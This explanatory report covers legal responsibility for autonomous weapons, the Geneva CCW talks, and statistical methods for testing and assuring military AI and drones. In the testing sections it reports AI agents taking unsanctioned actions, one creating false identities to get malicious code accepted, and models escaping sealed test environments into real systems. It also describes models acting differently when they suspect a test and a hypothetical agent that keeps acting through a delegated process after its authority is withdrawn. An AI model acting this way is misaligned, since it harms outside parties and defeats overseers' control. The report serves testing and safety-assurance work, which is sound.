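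The states' principle that responsibility must cover a weapon's entire life cycle also supports this, as does a framework from the engineering association IEEE that sets out the decisions people must make at each stage of a defence system's life. But a list of duties does not create criminal liability, and Bo and colleagues found no common understanding of what a responsible chain of command looks like for autonomous weapons. They recommend that states spell out what knowledge and care the law requires of each participant. They also think that digital logs could make investigations easier than for ordinary weapons, although unexplained decisions by the software could make them harder.

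### A duty that begins when a risk becomes knowable

The duties described so far depend on someone finding the error rate before the attack. Kwik (2025) argues in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute, that nobody has to foresee a problem that careful people could not have found, but that once the risk becomes knowable, armed forces should take all feasible steps to stop the harm from happening again.

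Kwik imagines drones that kill several civilians during a one-month operation. The software misreads a pattern in the local clothing, but only from a certain angle. Testers had included typical local clothes but had not tested them from that angle. He accepts that the first death may be a genuine accident. He is more concerned that several platoons had similar incidents and kept using the drones.

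In a second example, officers use a language model to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they write their requests in an urgent tone. In response, the model favours speed over accuracy and identifies civilian sites as targets. Nobody learns of this until an outside organisation publishes a report a month later.

As remedies, he proposes that states repeat their weapons reviews as evidence arrives from the field, and that commanders keep up with reports about the system and respond to them during an operation. Commanders could, for example, ban low-angle attacks in one region without waiting for new software.

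Platoons should pool their reports, because a single platoon may see too few mistaken attacks to recognise a pattern. Suppose ten platoons each make five flights a day for 30 days, and one flight in 200 ends in a mistaken attack caused by the clothing. Together they can expect 7.5 such attacks. But a single platoon makes only 150 flights, and about five platoons in six will see one mistaken attack or none. A platoon that sees one could honestly call it a freak accident. Across all ten platoons, the second attack will happen on about the eighth day on average. If they report to a shared office that recognises the pattern then and changes the rules two days later, the expected total falls from 7.5 to about 2.5.

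Kwik bases his framework on what he calls the overarching spirit of humanitarian law, and does not claim that the framework is binding law. He suggests that a broad reading of the existing duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians might support it. He assumes that users act in good faith and have already done the required tests and reviews.

The problem with that assumption is that reading a report can increase a person's legal risk. A commander who has read about the clothing and launches the same drone again can no longer claim ignorance. If courts looked only at what he knew, he would have a reason not to read the reports. Kwik's standard removes this incentive because it treats a risk as knowable if an ordinary reporting system would have revealed it, whether or not anyone looked. But the standard is best practice, so it can more easily support discipline or a change of policy than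 a conviction.

### What the claims from Ukraine establish

The June 2026 account of the ten Ukrainian drones that lost contact with their operators comes from a drone developer, who has a commercial interest in impressive results. Investigators would need logs, video or witnesses to establish whether the drones chose the targets themselves and whether the people they reportedly killed were Russian soldiers.

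A drone that has lost its radio link may be flying towards a target that a person picked earlier, rather than one it selected itself. It would then be semi-autonomous under the American definition. There are similar doubts about an older case. Bo mentions an allegation by a UN panel of experts that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link may have been used in Libya in 2020. Even if they were programmed that way, that would not prove that one had attacked anyone without a data link.

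The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report from November, cites activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts. It adds that they have not been widely used. Even if the Ukrainian account is true, it would not show that anyone broke the law, because enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets. A court would want to know what else the drones could have attacked.

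### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent the last three years drafting elements of a possible new instrument.

The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have affected designers directly. It called for ways to deactivate a weapon in time or make it destroy or disable itself, and for limits that keep it within a defined perimeter. It would have required people to take these measures into account in design and development as well as use. It also recommended legal reviews before deployment and, as applicable, throughout a weapon's life.

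The experts finished their report on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the group with keeping a description of autonomous weapons, a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final text no longer mentions design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

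For designers, the loss of "traceability" may matter more than the loss of "predictability". A duty to keep traceable records is easier to check than a duty to build predictable weapons, which had no threshold and would have left each state to decide what was predictable enough. Without records, a family or a court may never learn why a truck was attacked.

Before the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed stricter rules in a working paper, ICRC (2026). These would have banned autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowed the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The second rule would have made the farmer's truck safer if designers had left trucks off the target list, but software that mistakes tractors for tanks would still endanger farmers.

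The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the report. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. "Protocol" became "instrument", and "negotiate" became "elaborate" because Russia would not accept the stronger word. A reference to prohibitions and restrictions was also removed. Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report agrees with him on the outcome. On 21 November the parties agreed to spend two more years elaborating a possible instrument, with no commitment to make it binding.

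The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did that in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined it.

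## What can tests show about a system that behaves differently each time?

A lawyer can approve a munition for one road and forbid it on another only if someone has measured how often it attacks civilian trucks. If the munition's behaviour varies, a single run cannot measure that rate. Suppose a drone fails in 5% of its runs through a particular scenario, perhaps by losing the truck it should follow. If the runs are independent, the probability that it passes 20 in a row is 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, so more than a third of teams that tested it 20 times would see no failures.

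### How many clean runs does a claim need?

A system that fails with probability p passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who want to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough clean runs to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so testers need 59 runs without a failure. Cook (2010) explains a shortcut in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. After n runs without a failure, testers can therefore claim a failure rate below about 3/n.

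| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Shortcut (3/p) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 60 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 |

At ten flights a day, the last row would take more than eight years.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that the standard formula for such limits does not work when no failures occur. One common version puts a margin of about 2√(q(1 − q)/n) on either side of the observed failure rate q in n runs. If q is zero, the margin is also zero, which would wrongly imply that a drone with no failures in 20 runs can never fail.

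"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 5% or more, at most one test team in 20 would see 59 clean runs. It does not mean that this drone has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 5%, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the drone beforehand. Suppose half of a company's designs fail in 10% of runs and the other half in 0.1%. A new design that passes 20 runs still has about an 11% chance of being one of the bad ones. If only one design in ten is bad, the chance is about 1.4%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new results. These methods can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but testers have to explain the source of their initial estimate, and an estimate from the company that wants the contract deserves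 little weight.

Requiring 59 clean runs can also reject good systems. A drone that fails in only 1% of runs passes about 55% of the time. A plan that allows at most one failure in 93 runs supports the same claim, and the same drone passes it about 76% of the time. The team has to choose the plan in advance. If a contractor may take the 59-run test five times and report only the best attempt, a drone that fails in 5% of runs has a 22% chance of passing at least once.

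All these figures assume that observers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to drones. If observers notice only half the failures, 59 apparently clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%, not 5%. If every run lasts 20 minutes, the tests cannot reveal a fault that appears only after three hours.

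When some runs fail, testers can estimate the failure rate directly. In *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, or about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. But the runs involved seven models, and the institute's breakdown implies that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten failed runs, out of 43 (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, out of 35 (3%). The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

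Much rarer failures need far more runs to detect. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the internet from a test environment meant to be sealed and broke into a real organisation's systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). If each incident was one run, the rate is about 1 in 47,000, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of including any. The incidents depended on a misconfigured test environment, so the rate would differ in a laboratory with better or worse settings.

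### How to divide a test budget

Testers usually want to know how often a drone will fail across all the scenarios it may meet on its missions. With a budget of 1,000 runs, they could try 1,000 scenarios once each, or 100 scenarios ten times each. Some of the variation in the results comes from differences between scenarios, and some from luck within a scenario. If the testers choose m scenarios at random and run each one r times, the variance of their estimate is

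B/m + W/(mr),

where B is the variance between the scenarios' failure rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate.

Suppose a drone fails half the time in one scenario out of five and never fails in the rest. Its overall failure rate is 10%. The scenarios' rates are then 0.5 or 0, which gives B = 0.04 and W = 0.05. The ways of spending 1,000 runs compare as follows:

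| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 different scenarios, the estimate will usually lie within about 2 percentage points of the true 10%, and with 100 scenarios, within about 4. A team that ran each scenario ten times would need 500 scenarios, or 5,000 runs, to match the accuracy of the first plan. Repeating a scenario reduces only the second term of the formula, so a team that tests one scenario 1,000 times learns almost exactly how the drone behaves in that scenario but very little about how it behaves in others.

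This comparison treats a new scenario as no more expensive than another run of an old one. In a simulator that may be nearly true, but on a test range a crew may have to move vehicles, build a decoy or wait for fog. If setting up a scenario costs s times as much as one run, the best number of runs per scenario is about

r = √(sW/B).

In this example, if a new scenario costs as much as 20 runs, the best number is √(20 × 0.05/0.04) = 5.

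Repeated runs also help testers find out which scenarios are dangerous, a benefit that the standard error does not measure. The drone in the example has a weakness in about 200 of 1,000 scenarios. If the testers run each scenario once, the drone will fail in about 100 of these 200 and pass in the other 100 by luck. Ten runs of a scenario with this weakness will reveal it 99.9% of the time. If the drone fails in only 2% of runs of a scenario, testers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A sensible team might run many scenarios once, then repeat those in which the drone failed, nearly failed or could do the most harm.

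### Choosing among a billion combinations

The Department of Defense warns that the possible conditions for an autonomous system could easily number in the billions or trillions. For example, thirty factors with two settings each, such as day or night and jammed or clear, have about 1.07 billion combinations.

Combinatorial testing is a way of choosing which combinations of conditions to test. Suppose a drone can fly by day or at night, with clear or jammed radio, and over road or field. Four of the eight possible combinations can include every pair of settings: day, clear and road; day, jammed and field; night, clear and field; night, jammed and road. For 30 conditions with two settings each, eight well-chosen runs can include every pair. If the drone always fails at night with jammed radio, it will fail in at least one of those eight runs.

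The method misses failures that need three conditions together, unless testers use a larger set of runs. Non-determinism weakens it further. If darkness and jamming together make the drone fail 10% of the time, and two of the eight runs include both, the drone will pass both runs 81% of the time. Testers therefore have to repeat the whole set. They would need 29 runs that include this pair to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

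### What a failure rate leaves out

A measured rate applies only to the kinds of scenario that testers sampled. After 30,000 flights without a failure over a desert, a tester still has no measured failure rate for snow. The gap can be less obvious when many runs share a condition that nobody varied. A thousand flights in one calm week test the drone's software a thousand times but cover only one week's weather, so m in the test budget formula is 1 for weather.

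The failure rate in random tests is also a poor guide to what an enemy can achieve. Suppose a decoy has 20 features that an enemy can change, such as its heat, shape and paint, with two options for each, and only one of the roughly one million possible decoys fools the drone. A tester who tries 30,000 at random has only about a 3% chance of finding it. But if the drone flies a little closer each time the enemy gets one more feature right, the enemy can change the features one at a time and find the decoy in about 20 attempts.

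The rate applies only to the version the testers flew. A software update may change the drone's behaviour in ways that are hard to see from the outside, and a system that keeps learning in service changes without any update.

An AI agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive in a security researcher's sandbox, a closed environment for examining suspect programs. The Anthropic incidents happened in real systems that the models had reason to think were part of an exercise. Mythos 5 recognised in its reasoning that it was on the live internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though Anthropic said that even this model had gone further than the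 company wanted. A tester who had seen only one of these models could not have predicted how the other would respond.

A drone with a simple image classifier cannot tell that it is being tested, but its test results can mislead for a similar reason. If every target vehicle on the range carries the same white safety marking, the classifier may learn to identify targets by that marking. The drone will then do well in every test on that range but badly in battle, where targets don't carry the marking.

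### Simulation and its errors

Testers can run a simulator far more often than they can fly. The Department of Defense envisages software tests over trillions of simulated scenarios, faster than real time, with live tests to check them. It describes a cycle that begins with a single component, such as a camera and its target detector:

1. Testers run the component in a very large number of simple simulations.
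2. They set aside the conditions in which it almost always succeeds or almost always fails, because more tests there would teach them little.
3. They use the remaining conditions for slower and more realistic tests, including live ones.
4. If the realistic results disagree with the simulations, they look for a mistake in the simulator, correct it and run the simulations again.
5. They add another component and repeat the process until they are testing the complete system.

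This is an efficient way to choose expensive tests, but the second step has a weakness. If the simulator wrongly rates a condition as easy, nobody will test the drone there and discover the mistake. A team can reduce this risk by running some of its live tests in randomly chosen "easy" conditions. Thirty flights without a failure in such conditions would support a claim that the drone fails in fewer than about 10% of them. Such testing would catch a badly wrong simulator, but it would not show that the conditions are safe.

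Running more simulations reduces random error but does not correct errors in the simulator. If a drone fails in 0.1% of a million independent simulated runs, the random error in that figure is about 0.006 percentage points either way. But if the simulator leaves out glare on the camera lens, and glare makes the real drone fail on 2% of flights, the figure is wrong by about a factor of 20, and adding runs will not correct it.

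Testers have to compare the simulator with the real machine, and counting failures is a weak way to do this. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone fails on 1% of flights, and 50 live flights produce no failures. This would happen about 60% of the time if the prediction were right and about 8% of the time if the true rate were 5%, so it is some evidence for the simulator, but not much. Three or more failures would be much more informative, because that would happen only about 1.4% of the time if the simulator were right.

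Measurements such as stopping distance give more information per flight. The department advises testers to check that live results match the simulation in their variability as well as their average. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone takes 60 m to stop on average, with a standard deviation of 2 m. Live flights also average 60 m, so a tester who compared only the averages would approve the simulator, but the live standard deviation is 6 m. If the distances follow a bell curve and the fence is 65 m away, the simulator predicts that the drone will cross it on about 0.6% of flights, while the live data implies about 20%.

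Testers can also combine real and simulated parts. A real drone might fly over an empty range while a computer feeds its software data about simulated enemy radars. This tests how the drone responds, with its real engine and processor and in real wind, to threats that would be too expensive or dangerous to provide. But it does not test whether the drone's sensors would detect those radars.

The department calls simulation a complement to live testing, which fits its warnings about missing detail and too much trust in simulated results. A shorter passage in the same guidebook goes too far, describing simulation as a solution for "all operational conditions and edge cases". People can simulate only the conditions they have thought of, and a model of an enemy contains only the tricks its developers gave it.

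### Searching for failures

To find out whether a drone has a serious weakness, a tester should search for one as an enemy would. In the decoy example, a search program could change one feature at a time and keep any change that brings the drone closer. Testers often have an advantage over the enemy, since they may be able to read the classifier's internal scores instead of watching the drone from the ground.

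The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, names several methods. In fuzz testing, a program sends random and unexpected inputs to the software, such as a position report with a date in the wrong century. Such a test might have revealed the problem that shut down the F-22s' computers at the international date line. In differential testing, testers give the same input to similar programs and investigate any difference in the outputs. This is useful when nobody knows the right answer in advance, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the programs share, and some of Knight and Leveson's 27 versions did share mistakes.

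When testers search for failures, the failure rate in their tests can differ from the rate in service. Suppose jamming affects 1% of a drone's missions, but testers deliberately use it in half of their 1,000 runs. The drone fails in 50 of the 500 jammed runs and in none of the others, so its failure rate in the tests is 5%. To estimate its failure rate in service, the testers have to weight the results by how common jamming is. Jammed missions contribute 0.1 percentage points (10% of 1%). With no failures in 500 runs without jamming, the failure rate in those conditions could still be up to 0.6%, so the total could be about 0.7%. If the enemy learns about the weakness and jams every mission, the estimated failure rate rises to 10%.

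The manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from), evasion (inputs designed to make it err), interrogation (questioning it to obtain information) and extraction (recovering information from its data). A red team, a group of people who play the enemy, can invent a trick that no search program would try, such as walking towards a sentry robot under a cardboard box. But its members get tired, and the team costs money and may share the designers' assumptions.

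If the red team finds nothing, the result means little without a record of how hard it tried. A week's search by two people without access to the software supports a much weaker conclusion than a search by 20 specialists who had the code for six months. Neither supports a claim such as "the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000", because a red team does not draw its attacks at random from those a future enemy will use.

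### Field trials

Field trials use real machines, crews and terrain, so they can reveal problems that nobody put into a simulator. A simulation in which every drone boat had a working satellite link would have missed the Starlink outage that stopped the Navy's boats in August 2025. Testing each boat's software separately would probably have missed the poor communication between systems that contributed to that summer's accidents. The Department of Defense cautions that even tests of integrated components cannot reveal all the behaviour that emerges in real operations.

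Field trials are usually too small to establish a low failure rate. For example, the 14 clean test points of the Guardrails filter on the X-62A are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19% at 95% confidence, and even that figure assumes the points were a random sample, which they were not. To show a low rate, a team has to combine field trials with simulations that the trials have helped to validate.

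More trials would help. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to make testing more efficient, partly because a failed test of an uncrewed machine poses a different risk to human life. This is reasonable for a small drone over an empty range, but an uncrewed machine can still endanger people nearby. In one of the Navy's 2025 tests, a drone boat capsized the support boat towing it, with the captain aboard.

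Software tests can also affect outsiders. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. One agent then created false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code in a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm only afterwards, so it has since decided to add monitors that can block such actions during a test. A military team that searches for failures also needs to limit what its system can reach, because the search is designed to make the system misbehave.

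### Testing actions or testing limits

A team testing a patrol drone's geofence only has to check whether the drone stays inside it, so many different routes are acceptable. To test every action, the team would have to decide what the drone should do in each of billions of situations and then check whether it did so.

The fence is also easier to test because its designers know what makes it harder to obey. Testers can focus on the highest speed, longest delay and weakest brakes that the operating conditions allow. If the drone stops in time under those conditions, and the physical model is right, it will also stop in easier cases. Testers can't rank cases this way for a neural network, because it may recognise a truck at 500 m and at 300 m but not at 400 m.

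Testers can deliberately trigger the monitor that enforces the fence. Suppose the network flies dangerously close to the fence once in 1,000 flights. Waiting for this to happen 59 times would take about 59,000 flights. If testers instead send false commands that drive the drone at the fence, they need only 59 runs to claim that the monitor fails less than 5% of the time. If the network's and the monitor's failures are independent, the drone should cross the fence on fewer than 1 in 20,000 flights (1/1,000 × 5%).

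That multiplication gives the wrong answer if the same cause leads to both problems. False navigation signals, for instance, might send the network towards the fence and also make the monitor miscalculate the distance. The team should repeat the test with the position signal jammed, falsified and delayed. It also has to confirm the 1 in 1,000 figure, because the network could approach the fence much more often in a new place.

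The department's guidebook says that testers can accept weaker evidence about the autonomous software when a validated monitor is on board, because they can concentrate on whether the system stays within defined limits of risk. This reasoning is strong for a geofence or an altitude limit, but weak for a rule against attacking civilians, because no simple monitor can reliably check whether the system is following that rule.

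Tests also need to cover limits that people impose during a mission, such as an order to stop. Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a software agent to which the system had delegated part of the work keeps redirecting shipments through another service. The system would pass a test that relied only on the screen. The article recommends withdrawing permission halfway through a task and using independent records to check that every delegated process has stopped.

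It also warns that an average response time can hide dangerous delays. If 99 stop orders take effect in 1 second and one takes 60 seconds, the average is only about 1.6 seconds. If an unsafe action takes 5 seconds to complete, the team needs to know how often the delay exceeds 5 seconds. It would need 299 stops in a row within that limit to claim that fewer than 1 in 100 are late.

Tests should also include tasks that a system cannot complete without exceeding its permission. For example, a drone might have to find a vehicle parked just outside its permitted area. By the article's standard, crossing the boundary to find it would be a failure, however useful the result. AISI's experience supports this kind of test. In several runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat its task as impossible within the rules, and the institute thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely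 to break the rules. But the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

### Which tests must be repeated after an update?

A force that updates its drones each month cannot fly 30,000 new missions each time, although repeating every test after every update would be safest. Replaying recorded missions is cheaper. Suppose a team feeds sensor recordings from 30,000 flights to both the old and the new software. If the two versions make different decisions in 60 cases, people can examine those 60. If they never differ, the team can claim that the versions disagree on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 flights like the recorded ones.

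Replaying a recording through the old and new versions of the software works well for testing a single decision, such as whether an object is a truck. It works less well for a whole flight, because a drone that turns left where the old version turned right will soon encounter things that the recording does not contain. The team then needs a simulator. Randomness may also make the old version give different results when it is run twice on the same recording. Testers should measure how often that happens, or fix the random seeds, before they attribute a difference to the update.

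Repeated use can also make a set of test cases less reliable. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of a classifier, all of which fail on 5% of new images, and tests each on the same 100 images. If their results are independent, there is about a 53% chance that at least one version makes no more than one mistake. The developer might choose that version in good faith and report a failure rate of 1% or less, although it would still fail on 5% of new images.

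The Department of Defense therefore requires testers to keep an independent set of data that developers never see. The set should include both familiar and unfamiliar examples and grow over time. It offers less protection if testers report each mistake in detail and the developer fixes the system's errors on those particular images, because the hidden set then in effect becomes training data. Testers can describe the type of mistake without sharing the images, or stop using the images they have revealed.

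Even an apparently unchanged model may need new tests. According to the manual, training can produce different models from the same data, so if a company loses a classifier's files and retrains it, the result is a new classifier. The manual also asks testers to consider how compressing or converting a model to run on other hardware affects it. Changes in the surroundings can matter as much as changes in the software, so the manual calls for monitoring to detect when field data no longer resembles the test data, and for a way to return to an earlier version if problems appear.

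Test results for a system that learns in service describe only the version that was tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Nobody may notice until it fails to cross a ploughed field. Such systems can also lose the ability to handle rare events because they encounter so few of them in everyday use. Testers could allow the vehicle to learn only between missions and test each new version on a fixed set of rare but important cases before it goes out again.

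These official procedures do not cover some of the systems that armed forces now want to use. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. The guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action. So neither document covers a language model that proposes plans to a staff officer, although its output varies more visibly than the behaviour of most drones.

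### Testing the crew with the machine

All the failure rates so far have belonged to a machine in certain conditions. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that this leaves out the people who use it. He is answering critics who say that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to distinguish fighters from civilians. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon's reliability depends on where people use it. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert.
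2. It also depends on who uses it. A trained marine clears sand from the rifle and protects its moving parts, while a novice may not.
3. A system must be predictable to be reliable, and people differ in how well they can predict it, as a dog's owner can predict the dog better than a stranger can.
4. So nobody can say that a weapon is reliable in general, but only that it is reliable for a certain task with certain users.
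5. So unreliability cannot justify a general conclusion about autonomous weapons, although it can show where and how people should use them.

Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its view. If a crew fires one where there are civilian transmitters, the missile may destroy one of them. In that case the missile has done what its designers said it would, and Wood blames the people who used it in the wrong place. He also expects autonomous weapons to need many people to maintain, arm and repair them, and he expects those people's skill to affect how often the weapons work.

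The first two steps are convincing, and they explain why a single reliability score can mislead. The third step is weaker because knowing about a fault improves the result only when it leads a person to do something different. An owner who expects a rifle to jam can clean it or refuse to use it in a sandstorm, but a crew that has sent a drone out of radio contact can no longer act on what it knows.

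However, if a weapon proved unreliable with every crew and everywhere armies were likely to use it, that would be a good reason to ban it. If a weapon is safe only with an exceptional crew, that is a fact about its design, and its makers should not present ordinary crews' accidents as simple misuse, especially if they knew who would operate it.

Testers can put much of Wood's argument into practice by testing the crew and the system together. Wood doubts that a laboratory can capture what crews contribute in the field, but testers can bring ordinary crews to a range, keep them awake all night and jam their radios. Under the manual, testers should already be assessing whether users can predict a system's actions, recognise unexpected behaviour and respond in time.

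The formula for the test budget then applies to crews as well as scenarios. Suppose half of all crews fail on 2% of missions with a new drone and the other half on 18%, for an average of 10%. If four crews fly 50 missions each, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. If 40 crews fly five missions each, it is about 2.4 points for the same 200 missions. A manufacturer that sends its four best crews will get a consistent result, but it could be close to 2%. Half of the army's crews would then fail at nine times the reported rate.

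## What evidence would justify fielding such a system?

Even if a manufacturer's four best crews failed on only 2% of missions with a new drone, an army still has to decide whether ordinary crews should fly it, and where. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Its top claim is what the people who approve the system need to be true. The argument explains why several smaller claims together establish the top one, and each smaller claim rests on evidence such as a calculation or a trial. Assumptions are what the case relies on without proving, and counter-evidence is anything that suggests a claim is false.

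### A case for one drone

Suppose an army wants an unarmed surveillance drone to stay inside a fenced area 1 km on each side. As in the earlier braking example, it flies at up to 20 m/s, needs 60 m to stop, and has a monitor that makes it brake 65 m from the fence to allow for a position error of 5 m. If its satellite navigation and motion sensors disagree by more than 0.5 m per second, it treats the satellite signal as jammed or false and falls back to braking and landing where it is, which does not require it to know its position.

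The top claim is that the drone will cross the fence on fewer than 1 flight in 500. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. With a position error of up to 5 m, the monitor fails to stop the drone inside the fence less than 1% of the time | A proof that 65 m is enough, and 299 forced approaches without a crossing | Brakes, delay and wind in service match those in the trials |
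| 2. The drone needs the monitor on fewer than 5% of flights | 30 interventions in 1,000 flights | Future missions resemble those flights |
| 3. With a larger position error, the drone fails to land inside the fence less than 5% of the time | 59 trials with jamming, without a crossing | False signals move the measured position by more than 0.5 m per second |
| 4. The enemy interferes with navigation on no more than 1 flight in 50 | Intelligence reports | The enemy does not change its habits |

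On ordinary flights, the chance of a crossing is below 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. Interference adds at most 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. The total is at most 0.15%, about 1 flight in 670, so the top claim holds with a small margin. However, the first three claims each rest on a 95% confidence limit, so in the worst case there is only 85% confidence that all three hold.

The 299 forced approaches are necessary even with the proof, because the proof applies to a drone whose brakes take hold within half a second, and only trials can show whether the real drone's brakes do.

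Suppose a mechanic finds that on two freezing mornings the brakes took 0.7 seconds. At 20 m/s the drone would travel 4 m further and need a margin of 69 m. This is evidence against the first claim even if no drone crossed the fence, since all 299 approaches may have been in summer. The team could widen the margin, heat the brakes or forbid flights below freezing. The Department of Defense calls such challenges "defeaters" in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, and recommends that teams write down each one with their answer.

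### Taking away one assumption

Now suppose the army learns that the enemy can shift the drone's measured position by only 0.4 m per second, and the drone does not detect the shift. The error passes 5 m after 12.5 seconds and reaches 50 m after about two minutes. The drone then stops 45 m outside the fence, as in the earlier jamming example.

The third claim has failed, so the top claim fails too. If the drone crosses on every flight with interference, it could cross on about 1 flight in 49, ten times the rate in the top claim. The proof is still correct for errors of up to 5 m, and the forced approaches still show that the brakes work. The 59 trials with jamming don't help, because they all used faster interference.

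A wider margin would not justify fielding the drone, because a drift just too slow to detect could reach 600 m on a 20-minute flight, and the whole area is only 1 km across. The army could add a camera that compares the ground with a stored map, which would need its own trials. It could also keep the drone out of range of enemy transmitters and make a narrower claim about how it will behave.

### The York method

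*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a University of York method for building such safety arguments. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The method divides this into a claim about the system's operating conditions and a claim about what happens outside them. For the second, engineers have to show that the system recognises the boundary of those conditions, crosses it safely and has a strategy for keeping risk low on the other side. The surveillance drone's third claim, the one that failed, is of this kind.

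Engineers identify hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept", a set of requirements and constraints that deal with them. They then work down through the design, supporting each requirement with either direct evidence or more detailed requirements at the level below. For example, "stay inside the fence" might become "order braking at 65 m" for the monitor and "take hold within half a second" for the brakes.

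To deal with uncertainty, the method requires extra arguments about confidence at marked points. A team that lists its hazards, for example, must also argue that the list is good enough. Making that argument might have led someone to ask about cold brakes before the mechanic found them.

Hawkins and colleagues limit the method to work done before deployment, so it does not cover managing a system, or its updates, in service. It also covers only one autonomous system at a time, so it would not be enough for a swarm. They take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and point out that people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous machine as from an ordinary one. A force that uses the method therefore has to decide separately how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it.

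### British and American rules on uncertainty

British defence staff must follow JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Under this directive, a reliable AI system need not be entirely predictable, provided its behaviour achieves the intended outcome within acceptable limits. Teams must show this with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If a fast-changing environment leaves considerable uncertainty, the people who own the resulting risk must understand it and explain it to everyone involved in operating the system. For some applications, AI will be too difficult to assure, and then it "must not be adopted".

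The directive also allows a team to argue that AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This is a sensible starting point, but even if the average risk is the same, copies of a program can share faults that make them fail together. A hundred copies of a route-planning program may all make the same mistake on the same morning, which would rarely happen with a hundred human planners.

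The ministry admits in a cover note that the directive is in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive.

The US Department of Defense's manual on operational tests is binding, and requires the amount of testing to reflect the risk to users and missions. Testers must define the full range of conditions in which the system will operate and explain why they expect it to perform across that range. The manual does not require them to present this as an assurance case. The department's guidebook, which is not binding, recommends one, but says that overall confidence in a case is hard to calculate, especially when some of the evidence is subjective. The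 fourth claim about the surveillance drone is an example, since nobody can put a 95% limit on what an enemy will decide to do.

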